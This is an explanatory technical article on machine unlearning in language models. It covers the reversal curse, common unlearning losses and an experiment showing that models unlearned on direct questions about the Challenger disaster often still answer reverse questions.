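# Reverse questions about facts that a language model has unlearned in one direction

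## What is unlearned, and what is a reverse question?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. For language models, the motives are privacy, copyright and safety, because a model trained on text from the internet can repeat personal data, passages from books or dangerous instructions. European data protection law also gives people a right to erasure. Retraining a large model without the offending text would remove the knowledge, but it is too expensive to do for each request. Researchers instead adjust the finished model, usually with a short extra round of training, and then question it to check whether the knowledge is gone.

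The result can depend on how they ask. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, put one fact about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a model in three ways:

- "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

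All three questions are about the same fact triple, (Challenger, broke apart after, 73 seconds), which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. A direct question names the subject and asks for the object. A reverse question, which some papers call an inverse or reverse query, gives the object and asks for the subject. An indirect question also asks for the object, but it describes the subject instead of naming it, so the model has to work out which disaster happened in January 1986 before it can give the time.

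Peleg and colleagues include reverse questions because a direct question can't show whether a model has lost the fact or merely avoids saying "73 seconds" when someone mentions Challenger. In the second case, called suppression, training has blocked an answer in the output while the knowledge behind it remains in the weights.

Unlearning uses two sets of training examples: a forget set of content the model should lose and a retain set of content it should keep. Deciding what belongs in each is harder than it sounds. Someone who wants a model to forget the Challenger disaster presumably still wants it to know the year of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor. The model should also still be able to answer how many seconds Usain Bolt took over 100 metres, which has much the same form as the question about the break-up. Losing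 such knowledge is called over-forgetting.

Forget sets come as question-and-answer pairs or as running text. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous people but supplies no forget texts. Instead, it has the original model write passages about each person and uses those as the forget set. The format matters for reverse questions because of how language models are trained.

### Which tokens the loss acts on

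A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Ordinary training on the pair minimises the cross-entropy loss, also called the negative log-likelihood:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

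The sum runs over the answer tokens only, with the question as context. For the direct Challenger question, the loss therefore includes the probability of "73 seconds" following a text that includes "Challenger", but not the probability of "Challenger" following a text that includes "73 seconds", which the reverse question tests. Both probabilities come from the same weights, so a change aimed at one may also change the other, though the loss does not require it to.

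With running text there is no question to leave out, and the loss can cover every token $w_i$ of a passage of length $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Jin and colleagues use a loss of this kind to measure how well a model has memorised a passage. Consider the sentence "The Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff." An every-token loss also covers the word "Challenger", but only as the word that follows "The". The number comes later, so the model can't use it to predict the name. It can in "Seventy-three seconds after liftoff, the Challenger broke apart", where the number comes first. A few paragraphs of ordinary prose may well contain both orders, whereas a list of direct questions contains only one. Word order is also central to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that need "B is A".

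### Pushing an answer down

Most unlearning methods, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, set out, minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_F$ is computed on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is computed on the retain set, and the two weights $\lambda$ balance the two losses. The methods differ mainly in $\mathcal{L}_F$. The formulas below give the loss for a single example; training averages it over the set.

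Gradient ascent turns ordinary training around and makes the known answer less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Gradient ascent has no retain loss, and its forget loss has no lower limit. When the probability of an answer token falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from about −0.7 to −9.2, and training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Singh and colleagues saw the consequence in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 76% to zero on the forget set and from 60.1% to zero on the retain set. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

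GradDiff keeps this forget loss and adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on retain answers, so the model is trained on the answers it should keep while it unlearns the others. The forget loss still has no lower bound, and the retain loss has to prevent it from damaging the rest of the model's behaviour.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a direct repair for gradient ascent. The idea comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses; NPO keeps the worse response and drops the better one. Let $r = p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of the answer now, divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

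$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The derivative of the NPO loss with respect to $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which measures how strongly the loss pushes the answer's probability down. It equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, whereas for gradient ascent it equals 1 throughout. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its old probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also points out.

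PDU, short for primal-dual unlearning, changes how training sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) treats the retain loss as a limit to respect: make the forget loss as small as possible while the retain loss stays at or below a chosen value $\varepsilon$. Training works on

$$\mathcal{L}_F + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_R - \varepsilon)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. The weight rises while the retain loss exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. After a first stage that minimises this expression at a fixed $\lambda$, training alternates one step on the model's weights with one step on $\lambda$. The scheme accepts many different forget losses, so what defines PDU is the moving weight.

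Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and PDU all make the old answer less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. Peleg and colleagues show models answering questions about the unlearned facts with strings of repeated tokens, or with confident falsehoods about real people.

### Training a refusal, or disturbing the activations

Refusal tuning, which some papers call rejection tuning, supplies the missing target. It pairs each forget question with a fixed reply $s$ such as "I don't know" and trains the model on it in the normal way:

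$$\mathcal{L}_F = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, also trains a refusal. Its target is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. The difference lies in how it measures the distance between the model's output and that target:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\mathrm{JSD}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s_{<t})\,\|\,\delta_{s_t}\right)$$

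The distribution $\delta_{s_t}$ puts all its probability on the refusal token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the two results. It is at most $\log 2$ per token. On the retain set, JensUn uses JSD to keep the model's output distribution close to the original, even where the original is wrong, whereas GradDiff and NPO train on the correct answers.

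Singh and colleagues argue that the gain comes early in training. When the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.01, their formulas give a total gradient size at the output of 1.98 for the cross-entropy loss of refusal tuning and about 0.05 for JensUn. The retain loss starts with a gradient of zero because the model has not yet moved, so it does not counteract a large forget gradient at that moment, and unrelated abilities are damaged. Their training curves fit this account. A later version, JensUn++, is designed to produce refusals that read as proper sentences.

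RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the network. It alters the activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next, so that on forget texts they point in a random direction. In its standard form the forget loss for each token is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a scale. A retain term keeps activations on other texts close to their original values. RMU neither lowers the probability of a particular answer nor trains a reply; it spoils the material from which later layers would build one.

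Despite these differences, none of the methods has a built-in term for the reverse question. The forget loss covers the reverse direction only if someone adds reverse questions to the forget set or if the forget texts happen to state the fact in that order.

### Scoring what the model still reveals

The forget rate is the share of target facts that a model still reveals after unlearning, and lower is better. Computing it requires deciding whether a given output reveals a given fact.

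Jin and colleagues test unlearning by text overlap, using ROUGE-L recall. This measure takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the correct answer, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. It can be badly misleading for short facts. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The output "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5, while "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. On an unlearning test, a model that still knows the fact would therefore appear to have unlearned it more thoroughly than a model that gets it wrong.

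The alternative is to use a second language model as a judge. It takes the question, the correct answer and the output, and returns yes or no. Singh and colleagues instruct their judge to return yes even when an output both denies and states the fact, which suits a test for leaks. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and largely agreed with them. They saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree, but replacing the judge with a newer model changed the scores by no more than one point.

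The number of wordings makes a larger difference. An unlearned model may refuse a question as written and answer a paraphrase of it. Singh and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if no wording brings it out. For $N$ facts with $m$ wordings each, let $I_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if wording $j$ reveals fact $i$ and 0 otherwise. The worst-case score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le m} I_i^{(j)}$$

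An invented example with four facts and five wordings shows the effect:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of break-up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% | revealed |
| Date of the flight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | forgotten |
| Teacher on board | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | revealed |
| Size of the crew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | forgotten |
| All four facts | | | | | | 15% | 50% |

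A test that used only the first wording would give a forget rate of zero. The average over all twenty answers is 15%, and the worst case is 50%, because one leaked answer is enough to count a fact as leaked. The worst case can never be lower than the average, and the two are equal only when each fact leaks under every wording or under none. Adding wordings can raise the worst-case score but cannot lower it.

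The gap is wide. On RWKU's question-and-answer items, with the same judge throughout, a model unlearned with GradDiff gave 0% of the answers under the original wording and 22.1% in the worst case. On Singh and colleagues' set of 100 historical facts, LPF (which Peleg and colleagues call LKF), the rate for RMU was 43 points higher with worst-case scoring than with a single question. Some of these increases come from a second technique, in which the tester puts a few harmless questions and their answers before the forget question to make the model more likely to answer.

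Peleg and colleagues use the same rule in their benchmark, SUITE, with 15 variants of each question. They report separate rates for direct questions, reverse questions, direct and indirect questions together, and all three types together. Pooling question types gives a fact more chances to leak, so a pooled rate is always at least as high as the rate for each type it includes. For retain questions, they report an average score instead, because the model's usual behavior is what matters there.

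Worst-case scoring has its own weakness because it rewards lucky guesses. Singh and colleagues make this criticism of TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, where many questions need only a yes or a no and a paraphrased test gives the model repeated tries. Some reverse questions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Only five space shuttles ever flew in space, so a model that picked one at random for each of 15 wordings would name Challenger at least once about 96.5% of the time. Real models do not guess independently for each wording, so the true inflation should be much smaller. However, a model is still far less likely to guess "73 seconds" by luck than the name of a shuttle, so direct and reverse forget rates are not quite comparable even when the same judge scores both.

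## Why does learning "A is B" not teach a model "B is A"?

The gap between direct and reverse questions already appears when a model learns a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions that could not have been in any model's training data, then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small set of short sentences about them. Thirty of the people appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty only with the description first. A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each sentence came in 30 paraphrases.

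The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then gave the following shares of correct answers to questions it had not seen in training:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name.

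A model could score zero and still have learned something, because the right name could become a thousand times more likely without becoming the model's first choice. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs, and there is no sign that larger models do better. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the runs. In one run of the smallest model, the average log-probability was −10.69 for the right name and −10.54 for the random one; in one run of the largest, it was −10.47 and −10.28.

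Reverse accuracy also stayed near zero when Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, repeated the test on Llama-7B or enlarged the training set to about 40,000 documents. Another test used questions and answers, the format of many forget sets. Llama-1 models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly after training on instructions that put the question before its answer, but less than 7% after training on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question").

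The evidence is less direct for facts that models learn in ordinary pretraining. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. Because GPT-4 had supplied all 1,573 pairs itself, the gap on those pairs is wider than 79% against 33%. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Its training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap. Berglund and colleagues call the celebrity result tentative because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

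"B is A" is shorthand for a reversed fact. Swapping the names is not always enough, since *Alice likes Bob* does not imply that Bob likes Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test with pairs of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of". If training presents a fact using one relation, the reverse question must use the other. The reverse question about Challenger meets this requirement because it asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

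### Newer models, and facts in the prompt

The reversal curse also appears in newer models than those Berglund and colleagues tested. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on made-up facts. They gave the model many facts in both orders and the rest in only one, then tested it on the missing reversals. With ordinary next-token training, it still scored near 0%.

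*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. By that measure, the frontier models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. To count as known, a fact also had to be one the model could give correctly in answer to four questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse. The frontier models failed this test on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, but not when the models could choose from four options.

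Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reverse fact is present but hard to recall, though another reading is possible. A multiple-choice question includes the right name, so the model can check each candidate in the forward direction, for example by testing whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Success would then show only that the model had learned the fact in that direction. The same applies to their finding that "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, recovers 40–65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions. A model that thinks can list its own candidates and test each one.

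The reversal curse almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a sentence about an invented person and asked it to restate the sentence in the other order. Accuracy was 100% for every model size and both orders, except for one score of 96.67% from the smallest model. This works because a transformer has access to the whole prompt whenever it picks the next word. If the prompt says that Daphne Barrington directed a film and then asks who directed it, the model only has to find the matching sentence and copy her name. Without that sentence, the question contains only the film's title, and the model has to use its weights to produce the name.

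### What left-to-right training leaves out

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to the way in which next-token training breaks up the probability of a text. For a text of two tokens there are two ways to do it, and by the rules of probability they must agree:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

Left-to-right training on a text $x_1 x_2$ adjusts only the model's estimates of $p(x_1)$ and $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$. Someone who knew both for every possible $x_1$ could work out $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ with Bayes' rule, by checking how well each candidate predicts $x_2$. Training doesn't require the model to do that calculation, so its own estimate of $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ can be arbitrarily bad even when its left-to-right predictions are perfect. A longer text can be factored in more orders, one for each way of arranging its tokens, and ordinary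 training covers only one of them.

Their experiments fit the account. On a simple task with pairs of made-up keys and values, a model trained from left to right scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. The result was the same for 10,000 invented biographies, where the backward question gave a birth date and asked for the name. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages and tested it on the relations stated there. It scored 21% forwards and 5.2% backwards, and the backward score was about the same as before fine-tuning. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that the 5.2% came from pretraining text that stated the facts in the other order.

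If the objective is to blame, a different objective should help. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models that can train in two ways. One is next-token prediction. The other, blank infilling, hides a stretch of text and has the model write it again with the words on both sides in view. They fine-tuned the same models on the invented people of Berglund and colleagues, with the name first, and asked for the name:

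| Model | Training objective | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |

Llama-7B and Llama-13B, which support only next-token prediction, also scored zero in reverse. When Lv and colleagues adapted Llama to an objective like blank infilling, its reverse accuracy rose by about 70 points. Kitouni and colleagues had similar success when they hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trained the model to restore them. The model scored 100% in both directions on the simple task and 68% in reverse on the biographies. A later section discusses how such training affects the way a model stores facts.

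Blank infilling changes which words the model predicts and also gives it the text on both sides of the gap. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model and its loss the same and changes only the text. It uses every training text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. The model still predicts the next token from left to right, but in the reversed copy the object of a sentence comes before its subject.

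They compared four ways to reverse a text: by token, by word, by word but with names kept intact, and by random segments of up to $k$ tokens. Word-by-word reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". On a task with artificial names, ordinary training scored 0%. Word reversal scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five, while reversal with intact names scored 100% at every name length. A model trained on backward names has to put them back in order before it can answer, and apparently it can't do that reliably for longer names. The factorisation account predicts the same problem, because a reverse question needs the object before the subject, with the words within each still in their normal order.

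Llama-2 7B was tested on invented people like those of Berglund and colleagues. After fine-tuning on sentences with the name first, it could not produce a single name from a description. Reverse fine-tuning raised accuracy to 89.7% with intact names and to 99.0% with random segments of up to 25 tokens. Descriptions were harder to recover. For sentences with the description first, accuracy on the reverse question rose from 4.0% to 6.0% with intact names and to 70.0% with random segments. Keeping only names intact probably helped so little because it scrambles the many words in a description. Accuracy in the original order hardly changed.

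Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in pretraining, on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The baseline was trained on 2 trillion tokens in the normal order. The other models were trained on 1 trillion tokens in both orders, which took the same amount of computation. Given a parent's name, the baseline produced the celebrity child's name at least once in ten attempts in 3.9% of cases. The best reverse-trained model, for which 5% of the reversed text kept its names intact and the rest was reversed word by word, did so in 10.4%. Both figures are low, as expected for such small models, but the improvement is clear. General ability fell slightly, with the random-segment version averaging 48.8% on nine standard tests and the baseline 49.4%.

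Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that models fail because they don't understand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested that explanation in a controlled study with facts from a knowledge graph and rejected it. When the training text contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

### A lookup table with four words

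Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why training on "A is B" does nothing for "B is A", even though both use the same weights. An update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B to carry information about A would also make sense, in case someone later asks for A. But the researchers call the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, myopic because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A.

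Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically for simplified models. In the simplest case the model is a lookup table of scores, with one row for each current word and one column for each possible next word. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score for word $j$ after word $i$. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

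$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

Take a vocabulary of four words, A, B, C and D, with all scores at zero, so that every word follows every other with a probability of 25%. Now train on "A then B". The loss is $-\log p(B\mid A)$, which contains the scores of row A and no others. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes only that row:

$$S_{Aj}\leftarrow S_{Aj}+\eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[j=B]-p(j\mid A)\bigr)$$

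The bracket is 0.75 for B and −0.25 for each of the other words. With $\eta = 4$, the score of B in row A rises to 3 and the rest of the row falls to −1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Row B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A is now $e^3/(e^3+3e^{-1})$, or 94.8%. The probability of A after B is still 25%, the same as for C or D. Berglund and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

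A real network represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than keeping a separate row for each word. It calculates the scores from these vectors, so a training step on one order can also change the score of the other. Zhu and colleagues analyse a model of this kind in which the score of word $y$ after word $x$ is $x^\top\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. If both vectors have length 1 and we ignore the competing words, a step on "$x$ then $y$" adds $\eta\,xy^\top$ to the matrix. The forward score rises by $\eta$ and the reverse score by $\eta\,(x\cdot y)^2$. When the overlap $x\cdot y$ is 0.1, the reverse score rises by a hundredth as much as the forward score. Random vectors with 1,000 entries typically overlap by about 0.03, which reduces the fraction to about a thousandth. Zhu and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions the training loss can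 fall arbitrarily low while the reverse loss stays high, even if the model learns all the other pairs in both orders. The vectors in a trained model are not random, however, so the effect on the reverse score could be larger there.

There is also evidence that the curse is not a fixed property of left-to-right models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. When they trained it only on the husband's name, its accuracy on questions about the wife was 0%. They then reworded each fact to say, for example, that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, and added statements that carry no new information, such as that Bob's name is Bob and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50%, although no training example led from Bob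 to Alice. Their explanation is that gradient descent tends towards solutions in which the weight matrix is small in a certain sense, and that with the added statements the smallest matrix that fits the data also contains the reverse entries.

With the added statements, accuracy was almost 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long, and the plainer statement that the name of Alice is Alice did not work. The added statements do require the model to produce "Alice" as an answer. This agrees with a finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose masked training methods lost all their reverse accuracy when the model was never trained to produce the first-named entity. Ordinary pretraining text may also help in this way, as *RECALL* (2025) studies patterns that occur naturally in it and weaken the reversal curse.

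### Changing the sign of the step

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step above, so in the lookup table it subtracts where training added, and again only in row A. Suppose that pretraining has taught the model both orders, so that B follows A with a probability of 94.8% and A follows B with the same probability. Six reversed steps on "A then B", with the learning rate still at 4, have this effect:

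| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B after A | 94.8% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| A after B | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The decline starts slowly and then accelerates, because the size of each change is proportional to $1-p(B\mid A)$. The calculation never uses row B. The table can also represent refusal tuning if we add a column for "I don't know". Training raises the entry for that column in row A, which lowers the probability of B and leaves row B unchanged. The table cannot represent RMU, which works on activations.

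Unlearning on direct questions alone is predicted to leave a language model's answers to reverse questions largely intact. A model that no longer gives how long after launch Challenger broke apart should still be able to name the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds.

The reversal curse doesn't strictly imply that reverse answers will survive unlearning, though. The experiments on the curse teach a model a new fact in one order and find no improvement in the other. Unlearning starts from a model that has seen a well-known fact many times in both orders, and by then its weights may store the fact in a form it uses to answer both questions. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient argument does not rule out such symmetric storage. If a model stores a fact that way, making it less likely to answer in one direction could also make it less likely to answer in the other. Crude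 unlearning can also damage the whole model, as gradient ascent did in tests by Singh and colleagues, and the reverse answers would then be lost too.

The prediction also requires the model to have learned both orders before unlearning. If the four-word table had been trained only on "A then B", the probability of A after B would have been 25% both before and after unlearning, so there would have been no reverse knowledge to survive. Models probably meet this condition for famous events, because people write about them in every order. It is much less certain for obscure facts. Golovneva and colleagues point out that many facts occur rarely or only once even in a training set as large as the internet, and a fact that occurs once occurs in one order. An experimenter who teaches a model invented facts through direct questions, and then makes it unlearn them, should expect wrong reverse answers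 both before and after unlearning.

A fair test must therefore also ask the original model the reverse questions. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 90 of 100 direct questions and 40 of 100 reverse questions before unlearning. After unlearning, it answers 5 direct and 38 reverse questions correctly. The number of correct reverse answers fell by only two, but without the original model's score, a reader could attribute all 62 wrong answers to unlearning.

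## Does a model still answer in reverse when only direct questions were unlearned?

Peleg and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with the original model's scores as a baseline. They used six methods in turn to train a 3-billion-parameter model to stop answering direct questions about the Challenger disaster, and then asked it the reverse questions as well. After three of the methods, the model could still name the shuttle for at least 23 of 25 facts, as the reversal curse predicts. After the other three, it could do so for at most three facts. It is less clear how much either result proves, because all the reverse questions have the same answer.

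### How the benchmark works

SUITE, short for Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and the conservatorship of Britney Spears. The Salem trials are fairly self-contained, but the other three are harder to remove cleanly because the model should still be able to answer questions about the shuttle itself, Apple's products and Spears's songs.

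For each topic, Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts, which ChatGPT and the researchers then checked. Five facts define the event, such as the mission code STS-51-L, and the other 20 are more specific, such as which seal failed. The researchers told Gemini to include one detail per fact, keep each answer to one to four words, and exclude direct questions that a model could easily get right by luck, such as which of the two booster rockets failed.

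Each fact has one question of each type, and each question has 15 variants, of which ten are paraphrases and five are fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so a model can't do well just by avoiding one style of question. In the test, the model gets each variant once on its own and once after a few harmless questions, so under the worst-case rule a fact has about 30 chances to leak for each question type.

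SUITE's own training set contains both direct and reverse questions, and leaves out only the indirect ones, which are used for the test. Because the training includes reverse questions, a model's score can't show whether forgetting spreads from one direction to the other. Evidence on this comes from a smaller training set called LKF*.

### Training on direct questions only

Peleg and colleagues built LKF* to imitate the historical facts of Singh and colleagues, where 18 of the 20 forget questions about Challenger name the shuttle. LKF* has 400 forget examples, made up of the 25 direct questions from SUITE and 15 variants of each. The name is always in the question and the detail is always the answer. The retain set has 375 examples, made up of 125 questions with one paraphrase and one fill-in-the-blank version of each. These questions cover the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Apollo 1 fire,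 the Chernobyl accident, Apollo 13 and Voyager 2's visit to Uranus, but not the shuttle Challenger itself.

With each method, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten passes over this set. They chose a learning rate by comparing scores for direct questions, retained knowledge and general ability. The comparison did not include reverse questions, so nothing suggests that they tuned any method to forget in reverse.

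The table gives the share of facts that each model still revealed, with the number out of 25 in brackets. The second column counts a fact if the model revealed it in response to either a direct or an indirect question. The paper has no separate figure for indirect questions.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 92% (23) | 92% (23) | 100% (25) | 100% (25) |
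| NPO | 16% (4) | 28% (7) | 92% (23) | 96% (24) |
| PDU | 12% (3) | 24% (6) | 92% (23) | 92% (23) |
| RMU | 4% (1) | 80% (20) | 100% (25) | 100% (25) |
| JensUn | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 12% (3) | 12% (3) |
| GradDiff | 0% (0) | 12% (3) | 8% (2) | 16% (4) |
| JensUn++ | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |

After NPO, the model revealed four facts in response to direct questions, down from 23, but it still revealed 23 in response to reverse questions, down from 25. The results for PDU were almost the same. After RMU, the model gave only one direct answer but kept all its reverse answers. Someone who tested the RMU model with only direct questions would have concluded that it had forgotten nearly everything about the disaster.

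The results for NPO and PDU resemble those of the four-word lookup table, where the reverse answer survived. Neither method trains the model against answering "Challenger". But JensUn didn't train on "Challenger" as an answer either, and it still removed 22 of the 25 reverse answers. So in a real network, training on one direction can strongly affect the other.

In half of JensUn++'s forget examples, on average, the refusal directly follows the question. In the rest, some or all of the old answer comes first, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to output "73 seconds". These examples put the detail in the context, as a reverse question does, which might help to explain JensUn++'s result. But this can't be the main reason why JensUn++ and JensUn differ so much from NPO and PDU, because JensUn has no such step and left only two more reverse answers than JensUn++.

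### The direction of the question or the missing name

A reverse question asks for the name "Challenger" instead of the detail, so it also leaves the name out of the question. Either difference could lead the model to give a fact that it doesn't give in answer to direct questions. The indirect questions help to separate the two effects, because they also leave out the name but still ask for the detail.

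Subtracting the columns shows how many facts each step adds:

| Method | Revealed by direct questions | Added by indirect questions | Added by reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| PDU | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| RMU | 1 | 19 | 5 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

RMU has the highest reverse rate, but it is poor evidence for one-directional forgetting. After RMU, the model could still recall most of the facts when asked for the same details without the shuttle's name. RMU had mostly blocked answers to questions that contain "Challenger", for reasons explained in a later section.

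The NPO and PDU results are better evidence. Leaving out the name brought back only three facts with each method, and reversing the question brought back 17 more. The indirect questions were probably not too hard for so small a model, although they require an extra step of reasoning. The untouched model's score on indirect questions alone is missing, but the RMU model answered them about at least 19 of the 25 facts, and unlearning is unlikely to have taught it to do so. The NPO and PDU models probably started with much the same ability and lost most of it.

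### Forgetting the reverse through wider damage

General damage to a model can take its reverse answers with it, and the retain scores show how far this explains the three low reverse rates. Higher retain scores are better:

| Method | Reverse forget rate | All retain questions | General knowledge | Same form, other subject | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 100% | 51.1% | 86% | 36% | 44% |
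| NPO | 92% | 40.8% | 85% | 26% | 16% |
| PDU | 92% | 39.5% | 87% | 20% | 12% |
| RMU | 100% | 46.9% | 84% | 34% | 0% |
| JensUn | 12% | 45.7% | 88% | 24% | 0% |
| GradDiff | 8% | 23.8% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47.1% | 87% | 36% | 0% |

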